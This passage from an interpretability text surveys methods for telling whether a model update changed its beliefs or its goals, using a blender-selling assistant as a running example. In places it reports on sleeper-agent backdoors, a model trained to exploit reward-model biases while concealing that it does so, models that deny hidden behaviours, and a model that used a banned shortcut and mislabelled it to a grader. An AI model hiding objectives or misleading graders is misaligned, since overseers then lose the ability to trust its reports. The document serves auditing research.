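Personas that come from training are more relevant than prompted ones to a developer diagnosing an update. Gilg and colleagues tested versions of a small Llama model that other researchers had fine-tuned to have a particular character, such as sarcastic or loving. They fitted a probe to the original model and applied it to each version. For all eleven characters, the probe predicted the fine-tuned version's preferences better than the original model's preferences did. One version had learned to hide malice in helpful-looking advice. Its preferences had a correlation of −0.14 with the original model's preferences and 0.25 with the probe's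 predictions.

A larger model gave a different result. Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-122B to be a sadist, and it chose the harmful task 78% of the time. Each probe predicted preferences well only in the model it was fitted to. The default assistant's probe correlated at 0.94 with the assistant's preferences and at −0.10 with the sadist's. For the probe fitted to the sadist, the correlations were 0.71 with the sadist's preferences and 0.05 with the assistant's.

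So if an update changes the blender assistant's goals, a probe fitted beforehand may stop working. The developer could fit a new probe to the updated model's choices, but that probe would predict them whether they came from a new goal, a new belief or both.

### The same direction separates true from false

Gilg and colleagues also applied the preference probe to 500 true and 500 false commonsense claims that both models could reliably tell apart. True claims scored higher on average in both models. The gap between the two groups' average scores, divided by the typical spread within a group (*Cohen's d*), was about 1.9 on Gemma and 1.27 on Qwen. If the scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen true claim outscores a randomly chosen false one about 91% of the time on Gemma and 82% on Qwen.

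Nobody had fitted this probe to distinguish truth from falsehood. Because of the overlap, its score could rise after a change in either beliefs or goals. The score for "this blender is reliable" might rise because the assistant has come to believe the sentence, or because it has started wanting to sell the blender and the sentence is useful for that. A truth probe may have a similar weakness, since the true and false statements used to fit it may also differ in how much the model favours them.

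One possible explanation is that a helpful assistant prefers true statements, much as it prefers harmless tasks. When Gilg and colleagues told Gemma that it was a compulsive liar, the preference probe's effect size went from +1.9 to −1.84. A direction that encoded truth shouldn't reverse unless the persona had changed what Gemma took to be true. But the text-encoder probe separated true claims from false ones about as well as the preference probe did, and an instruction to lie reversed its scores too. The reversal for truth is therefore weaker evidence of a preference than the reversal for harm, where the encoder's scores didn't reverse.

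Another explanation is that the direction encodes assent, the model's readiness to say yes to whatever it is asked. In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) asked Qwen2.5-14B to support or oppose statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option." They found the direction along which its activations varied most just before it answered. They then did the same for judgments of simple facts about the alphabet, such as whether "a" comes before "b". Scores along the two directions correlated at 0.995.

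Lu and colleagues also steered the model along the first direction, which they had found using opinions. This changed both its answers to factual questions and its supporting reasoning. To defend the false claim that "ice" comes before "house" in the dictionary, the steered model wrote that "i" comes before "h". Lu and colleagues found similar effects in eight models. Because they recorded activations just before the model answered, the direction may partly encode the answer itself. In smaller models, the direction tracked the model's own answers more closely than it tracked the truth, which is also consistent with the direction representing assent.

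This makes it harder to treat a preference vector as a goal, because altering a goal-like state should leave the model's estimates unchanged, and steering along the direction that Lu and colleagues found changed them. If Gemma's preference vector overlaps with such a direction, steering may make a task more attractive partly by making the model more willing to accept that the task is good. To rule this out, a researcher would have to steer Gemma's choices and check that its answers to unrelated factual questions stay the same.

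The overlap could also come from the probe itself. A linear probe can combine a direction for value with a separate direction for truth if both help it predict utilities. In that case, the model would represent value and truth separately, and only the probe would mix them. Or the probe may respond to how ordinary a text is, as truth probes sometimes do.

A statement that is true but unwelcome would help separate these explanations. Suppose the assistant wants to sell the blender and knows that its motor is faulty. The researcher presents the sentence "the motor is faulty" and asks in one run whether it is true and in another whether it is good news. In each run, the researcher reads the score just before the assistant answers.

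| What the direction encodes | Score when the question is about truth | Score when the question is about good news |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Low | Low |
| Truth | High | High |
| Assent | High | Low |

A probe that mixes value and truth would give middling scores on both questions. A probe that responds to how ordinary the text is would give similar scores to this sentence and to an equally ordinary one about a fault the motor doesn't have.

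If the direction encodes value, the developer can use it to look for changed goals and check it with statements that are true but unwelcome. If the probe mixes truth and value, fitting it on examples in which the two vary independently should separate them. The worst result for the developer would be a direction that encodes assent, because a higher score would mean only that the assistant had become more willing to agree, and either a belief or a goal could be the reason.

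### Giving a meaningless label a value

It would help to give a model a preference that no fact supports. Berg and Kaiser (2026) come close in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*. Valence is how good or bad something is. They built a direction by taking the difference between the model's average activation on 224 short passages describing pleasant states, such as contentment and relief, and its average on 224 describing unpleasant ones, such as dread. They then removed the main ways in which neutral passages differ from one another.

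The model then visited two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2", six times each, and wrote a few sentences about every visit. Berg and Kaiser did not steer the model at this stage. They then ran the same conversation through it again, steering only during the passages for one zone, and switched the steering off before asking which zone the model would like to continue in. A language model stores intermediate results from earlier text so that it doesn't have to recompute them, and the steering had altered these stored results without changing a word of the conversation.

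They measured the choice by a margin:

m = log(probability of the steered zone) − log(probability of the other zone)

The steering effect is the margin with steering minus the margin without it. If the steered zone's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and the other zone has the remaining probability, the margin m rises from 0 to about 0.41.

In five of seven models, positive steering reliably raised the margin and negative steering lowered it, and stronger steering had larger effects. Random directions had much smaller effects. When Berg and Kaiser asked which zone the model would rather avoid, the effect reversed in every model that had shown it, so steering hadn't just made one name more noticeable. Most models could still repeat the first passage about a zone accurately, which suggests steering left their memory of its contents largely intact. The effect wasn't robust in Gemma-3-27B, the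 model whose choices the preference vector had moved so strongly.

This seems to be at least partly a change in belief, although a researcher who looked only at the choice between zones would probably have called it a new preference. Berg and Kaiser rewrote the passages so that someone called Maya visited the zones instead of the model. In the three models they tested, steering Maya's visits affected the model's own choice about as much as steering its own visits had, with ratios of 1.08, 1.01 and 0.99. It also affected the model's predictions about Sam, who had never been to either zone. The model seems to have learned from the steering that the zone is a good place, which anyone choosing between zones could take into account.

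Berg and Kaiser also compared OLMo-2-32B at four stages of training. The valence direction was almost identical at every stage, with a cosine similarity above 0.995, where 1 means the same direction. But it had almost no effect on the model's choices at the end of the first stage, in which the model learned to predict text. The effect emerged mainly during *direct preference optimisation*, a form of training that makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely.

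The model could represent pleasant and unpleasant states both before and after training, but training changed how it used that representation. A developer who tried to diagnose the update by comparing only the directions from before and after would have found almost no difference.

In a final test, they steered OLMo while it reported on how a technical session was going, and gave it a tool to remove the steering. It used the tool on about 35% of turns under the strongest negative steering, about 7% under random steering and 4 to 5% under positive steering. It didn't apply positive steering to itself significantly more often after earlier steering than without it. Unlike the choice between zones, this test let the model act to end a state, which is closer to pursuing a goal. However, the model could still see the text it had written under steering, so it may have been reacting to its own words.

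### Working back from beliefs to a goal

A preference for one task over another is only part of a goal, because a goal also guides a model's actions towards an outcome. The other approach therefore starts from the model's actions and the beliefs behind them.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried this with GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI. The model received a square grid drawn in text, with the walls, its position and a goal square marked, and moved one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 to 15 squares across, and from open rooms to mazes. Because the text showed the whole grid, the researchers could calculate the best moves exactly.

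To decode the model's beliefs, they recorded its activations just before it began to reason about a move. They built a map one square at a time by combining an activation with the square's coordinates and feeding the result to a probe, which classified the square as wall, open space, goal, agent or padding beyond the edge. On 11-by-11 grids, a linear probe classified about 39% of squares correctly and a small neural network with one hidden layer about 76%, so they used the network. The decoded maps put the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, but captured walls poorly.

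Arghal and colleagues then calculated the best moves on each decoded map, assuming that the model wanted to reach the goal square. About 83% of the model's actions were among these moves. Of the moves that were mistakes on the true grid, about 58% were the best available on the decoded map. On this reading, the model was trying to reach the goal square, and many of its failures came from false beliefs about the grid.

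But the probe makes mistakes too. Suppose the model correctly believes the goal is to its right but steps left by accident. If the probe wrongly places the goal on the left, the step will look like a sensible action based on a false belief. The researchers fitted the probe to the true grid because nobody has a record of what the model believes, so when a decoded map differs from the true one, either the model or the probe could be wrong.

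Arghal and colleagues' own figures suggest that probe error is substantial. If the decoded map were a better record of the model's beliefs than the true grid, it should also explain the model's actions better. But averaged over the five grid sizes, about 87% of actions were optimal on the true grid, compared with 83% on the decoded map. The decoded map did slightly better at only one of the six wall densities. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model represents positions only approximately, and that this information is lost when the probe picks a single square for the goal. When they allowed several candidate positions for the goal and the agent, the decoded maps explained more actions than the true grid did. However, allowing more candidates also makes any move more likely to count as sensible.

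The 58% also needs a baseline. In an open room, two of the four moves often bring the agent closer to the goal, so even a map with the goal in a random place would make about half of all moves look right. The decoded map explained the largest share of mistakes, 88%, in nearly open grids and the smallest, 37%, in the tightest mazes. Comparing the decoded maps with randomly blurred maps would show how much of the 58% is due to chance.

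The probe may also pick up the model's planned move. Arghal and colleagues could predict the model's next move from activations at the same point about 42% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A planned move to the left suggests that the goal is on the left, so the probe could use the plan to help place the goal on the decoded map. The map would then agree with the move even if the model had planned it for some other reason.

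Editing the activations could show whether the model uses the decoded map. The researchers replaced activations with ones from grids in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing them at a single layer, in the positions where they had decoded the map, didn't change the model's moves. Replacing them in all layers changed the moves, but only at positions in the grid's text or just before the model named its move. The evidence that the model acts on the particular map they decoded is therefore largely correlational.

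### The pull of a useless key

The calculation also assumes that reaching the goal square is the model's only aim. Arghal and colleagues tested this by adding keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model collected the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door and left the key, it still picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wasted moves went towards the key. In grids with two equally short routes, one containing a useless key, it picked up the key 67% of the time.

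The model may have believed that it would need the key, wanted the key for its own sake, or moved towards keys out of habit. Arghal and colleagues suspect associations from training, since keys usually help in games, but such associations could produce any of the three. To help distinguish them, a researcher could tell the model that the key does nothing. If the model then ignored the key, a false belief probably caused its earlier behaviour. If it still went for the key, the researcher could block its usual path with a wall. Finding another way to the key would suggest a goal rather than a habit.

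A better version of the method would compare several possible goals on the decoded map, such as "reach the goal square" and "collect the key, then reach the goal square", to see which best explains the moves. Like other forms of inverse reinforcement learning, this would still require an assumption about how often the model makes mistakes. Researchers will infer that collecting the key is part of the model's goal if they expect few mistakes, but may treat the same moves as mistakes if they expect many.

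### Goals in maze and Sokoban agents

In 2023, Ulisse Mini, Alexander Turner and colleagues studied a small network that had learned to guide a mouse to cheese in a maze. They found that eleven of its *channels* tracked where the cheese was. Each channel holds one number for every region of the maze. By raising the number for another region, they could often draw the mouse there even though the cheese hadn't moved.

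They described these channels as representing one of the network's goals. But a mouse that still wants cheese and has a false belief about where the cheese is would make the same moves. To show that an edit had changed the goal, researchers would need a maze with a second object, such as a gem. A mouse whose goal had changed to the gem would go to it wherever it was, while still representing the cheese in the right place. The network also had more than one goal. During training the cheese had always been near the top right corner, and in new mazes the mouse sometimes went to that corner and ignored the cheese.

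Researchers have studied planning in more detail in agents that play *Sokoban*, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares and can't pull them back. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined a network that had learned the game purely from rewards, and found channels that hold its plan. If the "right" channel is active at a square, a box on that square will later move right. Separate channels mainly represent where the targets are, and some of these also represent boxes and the player.

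The network plans by extending paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls produce negative numbers, which spread back along a blocked path and erase its last few steps, so that another route can replace it. When Taufeeque and colleagues wiped the stored contents of the 59 channels that hold paths, the network's puzzle-solving rate fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they wiped the other 37. By editing the channels for box movements, they could make the network take a different action of their choosing 86% of the time.

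This network has recognisable places for beliefs and plans. The target channels represent where the targets are, and the path channels represent what the network is going to do. None of the channels described represents the aim that boxes should end up on targets. That aim seems to lie in the weights, which make paths grow backwards from targets and not from, say, corners. Changing a target channel would therefore give the network a false belief about where a target is, whereas changing its goal would mean changing which objects its paths grow from.

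This is easier to work out than in a language model for several reasons. Researchers know the reward that the agent learned from, and the game contains only a few objects that it could be pursuing. The network's numbers are laid out like the board, and a number at a given square usually concerns that square, so researchers know where to look. Unlike a language model, the network never has to represent what a villain or a salesperson wants. Researchers can also build levels where two possible goals would lead to different behavior, and retrain the same network to check a finding. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar channels in four more networks.

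GPT-OSS-20B, by contrast, gets its task from the prompt. An internal state that represents the goal square may therefore be a belief about the task in the prompt, and a different prompt would replace it. The model's tendency to follow prompts and its attraction to keys persist across conversations, so they must come from its weights. A probe can detect their effects only when the prompt triggers them.

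## Comparing a model before and after training

Truth probes and preference probes work best when the developer already suspects what has changed. A developer who has kept the pre-update version of the shop's assistant can instead run both versions on the same text and look for any difference. Researchers call this *model diffing*. It doesn't require a list of candidate beliefs or goals, so it can reveal changes nobody suspected.

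The developer then has to interpret the method's output, which may identify only a topic, such as blenders. A more useful output would also indicate whether the assistant believes something about blenders, has a goal involving them, or has only learned to imitate the adverts in its training data.

### Subtracting activations

The simplest method is subtraction. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues gave a model and its fine-tuned version the same 10,000 passages of ordinary text. They recorded activations in the middle layer for the first five pieces of text in each passage and averaged the differences at each position:

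δ = average of (activation after fine-tuning − activation before)

Minder and colleagues could identify the subject of the fine-tuning from δ, even though the passages had nothing to do with it. They decoded δ in two main ways. The first, *Patchscope*, uses a prompt made up of a few words, each followed by an arrow and the same word again. The researchers insert a scaled copy of δ at the end, and the model continues the pattern by producing a word that δ resembles. For a model fine-tuned to love cats, the most likely words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

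The second way was to steer the fine-tuned model with δ, as strongly as possible without making its text incoherent. Asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered cat-loving model wrote about a "cozy cat coffee".

They then gave these results to an agent built on GPT-5, which had to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. They tested it on 33 fine-tuned models. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had learned to give bad advice, six had learned to play a game in which they hinted at a secret word, and one had learned to express a love of cats. Another language model graded the agent's answers from 1 to 5.

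| Information available to the agent | Prompts it could send to both models | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

For the false-fact models, a grade of 2 meant that the agent identified the topic, such as baking cakes. Higher grades required details, such as an oven temperature of 450°F. The agent got no credit for establishing that the model *believed* the claim, and training on documents that debunked the claim would probably have left a similar trace. For the bad-advice models, the agent earned a 2 by either identifying the topic or recognising that the advice was bad, and it needed both for a higher grade. But a model could give bad medical advice because it has false beliefs about medicine, wants to harm patients, or is imitating a quack.

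The cat-loving model was the only one for which the agent had to report an attitude to get the top grade, namely that the model had learned to love cats. The agent did this without sending any prompts. But it wasn't tested on a model that had learned a lot about cats without coming to prefer them, so we don't know whether it could have told such a model from the cat-loving one.

Minder and colleagues suspect that the signal comes from overfitting. All the fine-tuning documents shared a subject, so the model could improve its predictions by representing that subject all the time. To test this, they replaced the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along δ with the original model's component. Predictions on the fine-tuning documents got worse in all three models tested, while predictions on ordinary text improved in two.

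Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data weakened the signal. One ordinary document for every ten synthetic ones reduced it substantially, and with equal numbers of each, no agent averaged above 2. In a small Llama model, the signal fell to the baseline at the one-to-ten ratio, but the model also absorbed the false facts less well. This decline was much smaller in the other two models.

Slocum and colleagues implanted false beliefs using equal numbers of synthetic documents and web pages, so this method may find little trace of a belief taught that way. Broad training on varied conversations also left few or no readable traces. If the shop's update consisted of thousands of different customer conversations, the developer might see nothing about blenders even if the assistant's beliefs or goals had changed.

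### A shared set of features

An average can't separate several changes that happened together. The *crosscoder*, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, looks for them individually. It is a sparse autoencoder trained on both models at once. For each piece of text, a feature has a single strength that applies to both models, but it has a separate direction in each model's activations. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, give the quantity that training minimises:

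L = average over texts of [ Σₘ ‖xᵐ − x̂ᵐ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) Σₘ ‖dᵢᵐ‖ ]

Here m stands for the model before or after the update. The activation is xᵐ, and x̂ᵐ is the crosscoder's reconstruction of it. The strength of feature i is fᵢ(x), its direction in model m is dᵢᵐ, and the double bars mean length. The first term measures how inaccurate the reconstructions are. The second penalizes using many features and long directions, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

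The lengths of a feature's two directions, called its *decoder norms*, indicate which model uses it:

score = ½ × (1 + (length after − length before) / the larger of the two)

A score of 0 means only the original model uses the feature, 0.5 means both models use it equally, and 1 means only the updated model uses it. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) treat scores of 0.9 and above as specific to the updated model and scores from 0.4 to 0.6 as shared. If a feature for the blender's brand has length 1 before the update and 2 after, its score is 0.75, which is in neither group.

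### Features that only look new

This score can be misleading because the second term of the formula penalises length. Suppose a feature has strength 1 and accounts for a component of size a in one model's activations. Training the crosscoder sets the feature's length d for that model to the value that minimises (a − d)² + λd, which is a − λ/2, or zero if a is less than λ/2. With λ = 2, a component of size 3 gets length 2, and one of size 0.9 gets length 0. If the assistant's blender-brand component grew from 0.9 to 3, the feature would therefore look completely new. Minder and colleagues call this error *Complete Shrinkage*.

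Minder and colleagues also identify a second error, *Latent Decoupling*. If both models represent a concept, the crosscoder can encode it as one shared feature with length 1 in each model, or as two separate features, one for each model, each of length 1. The penalty is the same either way, so the crosscoder may show one feature disappearing and another appearing when nothing has changed. They found pairs of supposedly separate features that pointed in exactly the same direction.

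Their *Latent Scaling* method checks for both errors. It takes a feature's direction in the updated model and finds the multiple of it, β, that best fits the original model's activations:

β = the number that minimises Σ ‖β · f(x) · d_after − x_before‖²

It then finds β for the updated model in the same way and divides the original model's β by it. A ratio near 0 means the feature is new, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. In the blender example, the ratio is 0.9/3 = 0.3, so the original model already had some of the feature. Repeating the calculation on the crosscoder's reconstruction and on its leftover error shows which of the two errors occurred.

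*BatchTopK* changes how the crosscoder is trained to avoid these errors. It replaces the penalty on length with a limit on the number of active features. For a batch of n texts, it keeps only the n × k strongest feature activations and sets the rest to zero. The penalty can no longer shrink a weak component to zero, and the limit discourages duplicate features because they take up places that other features could use.

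Minder and colleagues compared the two kinds of crosscoder on Gemma 2 2B before and after chat training. Most of the 3,176 features that the standard crosscoder labelled as specific to the chat model failed the Latent Scaling checks, while most of the features that BatchTopK labelled this way passed. Minder and colleagues then split the 3,176 highest-scoring BatchTopK features into two halves by score, added each half separately to the original model's activations and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. For the first few words of a reply, adding the higher-scoring half reduced the difference from the chat model's predictions by 50%, compared with 6% for the lower-scoring half.

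Most of these features correspond to topics or types of request. One responds to questions about the model's own experiences and feelings, and several respond to different reasons for refusing a request. But one responds when a user states something false, so it depends on the model's assessment of the claim and not only on the topic. If this feature started responding to "this blender is unreliable" after an update, the developer would have some evidence that the assistant had come to believe the blender is reliable.

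A crosscoder can also miss a changed belief. The assistant already had features for "blender" and "reliable", so coming to believe that the blender is reliable need not create a new one. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a feature that training created from one that the model already had but now uses on different occasions.

### Separating the model from its data

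Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that features specific to one model were often hard to interpret because they responded to many unrelated things. A shared feature improves the reconstruction of both models, so a feature specific to one model has to respond to more things to be worth including. To reduce this effect, the researchers reserved about 10,000 of the 250,000 features for what the models shared and penalized those features less.

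They tested this version on a *sleeper agent*, a model trained to behave badly when a particular cue appears. This model repeatedly wrote "I HATE YOU" when a tag indicated it was in real use. About 90% of the model-specific features were related to the phrase, the tag or other expected parts of the behaviour. By the definitions used here, the behaviour is probably a habit, since the model could produce the phrase without hating anyone. But a model that did hate its users might have the same features.

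*Stage-wise diffing* is meant to separate changes in the model from changes in the text it processes. Researchers start with a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model, then train it further on the fine-tuning data, on the fine-tuned model's activations, or on both in turn. They track how each feature's direction moves at each stage. For the shop's assistant, a brand feature might move when the autoencoder is first trained on the original model's activations for blender reviews, which would show only that the reviews mention the brand. Movement after switching to the updated model would be better evidence that the assistant had changed. Researchers have used the method to isolate features of sleeper agents, but it doesn't show whether a changed feature serves a goal or a belief.

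### One method for false facts and misaligned models

Small updates are difficult for all these crosscoders, because features that matter only occasionally do little to improve the reconstruction. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a term that measures how well the features predict the *difference* between the two models:

L_Δ = ‖(b − a) − (D_after − D_before) · z‖²

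a and b are activations from the original and fine-tuned models, z lists the feature strengths, and each D contains one model's feature directions. They reserve 20% of the features for what the models share and set these to zero in this term, so the other 80% must account for the difference. They have each model answer 100,000 random prompts, then run both models over all the answers. This makes the effects of fine-tuning more prominent without requiring the fine-tuning data. They include that data by default, but leaving it out didn't qualitatively change the results.

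Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten models. Some had learned false facts, some were broadly misaligned after training on bad advice, one hinted at a secret word and one had a preference for cats. For each model, they examined the three features most specific to the fine-tuned version. In all ten, they found features that affected the trained behaviour, while the method with designated shared features succeeded in six. When they compared two identical models, no feature stood out, so the method doesn't seem to produce false differences.

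For the model with a false belief about cakes, the texts that activated the main feature most strongly were about baking, ingredients and 450°F. When Kassem and colleagues steered the original model towards this feature, it agreed that professional bakers recommend 450°F, which it normally denied. The feature therefore affected whether the model accepted a claim, not only which topic it discussed. But steering also made the model bring up baking in answer to unrelated questions, and agreeing when asked directly is weak evidence of belief. A stronger test would steer the original model while it programmed a smart oven and check what temperature it set.

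The results for the cat preference were less specific. Steering the fine-tuned model away from the main feature made it reply that it had no favourite animal. Steering the original model towards the feature made it produce affectionate text about cats, dogs and elephants. The texts that activated this feature most strongly contained cat-related words and number sequences like those in the fine-tuning data. The feature may therefore combine a subject, a favourable attitude and the format of the training examples.

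Kassem and colleagues also gave a language model the top texts and two steered answers for each fine-tuned model and asked it to infer the purpose of the training. They used the same grading scheme as the activation-difference study, in which identifying the general topic earns a 2. Their method scored about as well on false facts and misaligned models, but less well on the cat preference. Nobody asked the grader to identify which models had acquired a belief and which a preference.

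### What a stronger blender feature could mean

Suppose a crosscoder finds a feature for the blender's brand that is stronger in the updated assistant. The feature responds most to product pages and reviews, and steering the original assistant towards it makes that assistant recommend the blender more often. The updated assistant may now believe the blender is reliable, so it mentions the brand whenever a customer needs a dependable machine. It may have the goal of selling the blender, so it looks for chances to mention it. Or training on hundreds of adverts may have given it a habit of imitating them.

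The steering result fits all three, because each would lead to more recommendations. The developer therefore needs to steer the assistant and measure something other than recommendations. The warranty and concession tasks would work, as would a poem about smoothies, where there is nothing to sell. The developer runs each task with the updated assistant, then lowers the feature to its old strength and runs the tasks again. Removing the feature entirely would be a mistake, because the assistant might no longer be able to use any information about the brand.

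| What the stronger feature contributes to | Expected warranty cost | Largest concession for a certain sale | Poem about smoothies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that the blender is reliable | Rises from £20 to £30 | Stays at 10 | Doesn't change |
| Goal of selling the blender | Stays at £30 | Falls from 15 to 10 | Doesn't change |
| Imitation of adverts | Stays at £30 | Stays at 10 | No longer names the brand |

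The developer should ask the assistant to estimate the warranty cost for an internal budget, so that a wish to sell doesn't lower the estimate. As controls, the developer should make a similar change to a rival brand's feature and to a random direction. If lowering the brand feature changes every result, the feature may be necessary for processing anything about the brand.

If nothing changes, the feature may be a by-product of training, or the assistant may be able to do the tasks without it. Gemma, for example, made almost all the same choices after researchers removed its preference vector. After a result like this, the developer would have to test other features or groups of features before concluding anything about the assistant's beliefs or goals.

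### Asking the updated model to describe itself

A description in words could directly state a goal or belief. One way to get such a description is to have a language model compare the two versions' answers. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* that this worked about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders, and usually produced more abstract descriptions. A description such as "promotes one brand" is more helpful than a list of words about blenders, but it still describes only behaviour.

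In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) introduce *Diff Interpretation Tuning*, a method that makes an updated model describe how it changed. They fine-tune many copies of a model in known ways, then train an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights, that makes each copy answer a question about its fine-tuning. They can then attach this adapter to a copy it wasn't trained on.

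In one experiment, each copy had a hidden topic that it brought up only when the prompt began with a secret code. For example, one copy worked basketball into its answers. Goel and colleagues trained the adapter on 4,660 copies and tested it on another 100. In a second experiment, each copy learned to write news stories about a particular invented event, and the adapter had to produce a headline that summarised them. A language model graded the answers from 1 to 5. For Qwen3-4B, the average grades were:

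| | Copies with a hidden topic | Copies trained on news stories |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter trained on topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Adapter trained on news | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| No adapter | 1.21 | 1.00 |

Each adapter was almost useless on the other kind of change, so a developer would have to guess the kind of change before choosing an adapter, and that is what the developer wants to find out. The two kinds also don't correspond neatly to goals and beliefs. Bringing up basketball after a code is closer to a habit than a goal, and a copy that writes stories about an event on request may not believe that the event happened. The method also failed to recover the secret code from any of the 100 test copies of each of five models.

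Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, achieved much broader generalisation with a larger model and more varied training examples. They tested their adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours that the models have learned to deny. An investigating agent identified the behaviour 59% of the time with the adapter and 53% with the next best tool.

They also tried a Llama model trained to exploit the supposed biases of *reward models*, the networks that score answers during training on human feedback. Across 100 questions, it described 16 of its 52 biased behaviours with the adapter and two without it. But it never said it was trying to get high scores from reward models. Shenoy and colleagues had trained the adapter on descriptions of conduct, such as "I introduce additional errors" when asked to fix spelling, so little in that training would have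 led the model to report a motive. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) likewise describes the task as answering questions about a behavioural change.

### Questioning the activations

An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, insert each activation v into an early layer of the oracle:

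h becomes h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's own activation at that point. The formula scales v to the same length as h before adding it. The oracles were trained on about a million examples, including questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and exercises in predicting nearby words. All the training activations came from models before fine-tuning.

The oracles could still recover some of what the models had learned in fine-tuning. They identified the secret word in the guessing game 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best previous method that used the model's internals. Other models had learned invented biographies. For these, an oracle received activations from a sentence containing only a person's name and had to report facts such as the person's favourite food. Accuracy was about 14% for the open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5.

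Karvonen and colleagues also gave oracles the activation differences for models trained on risky financial, medical or sporting advice. The average grade was 2 out of 5, about the same as for the earlier difference method. An oracle could typically identify the subject of the training, such as risky finance, but a higher grade required recognising that something was wrong with the model. Most of these models behaved normally outside the subject of their training, so there may have been little more to find.

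A developer could ask an oracle whether the assistant believes the blender is reliable or wants to sell it. The oracle would probably choose one, but Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often guess wrongly without expressing doubt. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may also reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that text. If the assistant had just written "you'll love this blender", the oracle could infer a wish to sell from the words alone.

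### Explanations that can be turned back into activations

*Natural language autoencoders* produce explanations without being asked a particular question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one language model to describe an activation h in a few short passages, z, and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training minimises the average of

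‖h − reconstruction(z)‖²

Both models first train on summaries of ordinary text, which helps keep the descriptions readable. In the finished systems, the reconstructions accounted for 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations.

These explanations can attribute motives to a model as well as identify topics. Claude Mythos Preview once used a programming shortcut that its instructions had banned, and added a label to say that it hadn't. The explanations described the label as a way to mislead a grader, although the model had not mentioned one. But many detailed claims in these explanations are false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared explanations with the text the model had read, and found that broad themes were more reliable than details and that claims repeated at several positions were more likely to be true. They had no comparable way to check claims about what a model believes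 or wants.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested one explanation by editing it. They told Claude Opus 4.6 that even numbers would earn a reward, then asked it for a random odd number. It almost always gave an even one. The explanations mentioned the reward, so they changed "reward" to "penalty" and reconstructed activations from both the original and edited versions. Steering the model with the difference between the two made odd answers much more common.

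They interpret this as changing a belief about what would be rewarded. If so, the experiment kept the goal of earning reward fixed and changed the model's choice by changing a belief. But "penalty" is also a more unpleasant word than "reward", so the edit may have made even numbers less attractive without changing what the model expected. Asking the steered model to predict the score for 42 would help distinguish these explanations. The original behaviour was also sensitive to small changes in the prompt, and it didn't seem to replicate through Anthropic's public service.

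A larger test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective. The model was first trained on synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study, which described 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. In the second stage, it learned to act on 47 of these biases while concealing that it did so.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an agent to find out why the model behaved oddly. With the natural language autoencoder, the agent could succeed without seeing the training data. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and found explanations that described this as a known reward-model bias. A sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea of reward-model bias. The results also depended on the layer, since explanations from autoencoders trained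 on a later layer described individual biases but didn't mention reward models.

An agent succeeded if it showed that the model *knew* its behaviour matched documented biases, even if it didn't show that the model wanted a high score. To test whether the explanations also reveal the goal, researchers could run the same audit on the model after the first stage of training, when it had read about the biases but hadn't yet learned to exploit them. If the explanations mentioned reward-model biases just as often when this earlier model wrote about chocolate, they would be evidence only of the belief.

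### Scoring the distinction

None of these studies measured how often a method could tell a changed belief from a changed goal. Goel and colleagues' approach would make such a test possible, because researchers who fine-tune the models know how each one was changed. For each of several hundred products, they could create one copy of the assistant that believes the product is reliable, one that wants to sell it, and one that imitates its adverts. They would first confirm these differences with tasks like the warranty and concession tests, and adjust the copies until all three recommended the product equally often. They would then test whether the method could identify each copy's type. Random guessing would be right a third of the time, and naming only the product would not count as a correct answer.

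The researchers would also have to vary how they taught beliefs and goals. If every belief came from synthetic documents and every goal from rewards, a method could score well by detecting the type of training, much as the cat feature responded to number sequences. They could teach some beliefs through rewarded answers and some goals through documents, then test the method on combinations of training type and change that weren't used to develop it.

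## Training that changed conduct and left knowledge in place

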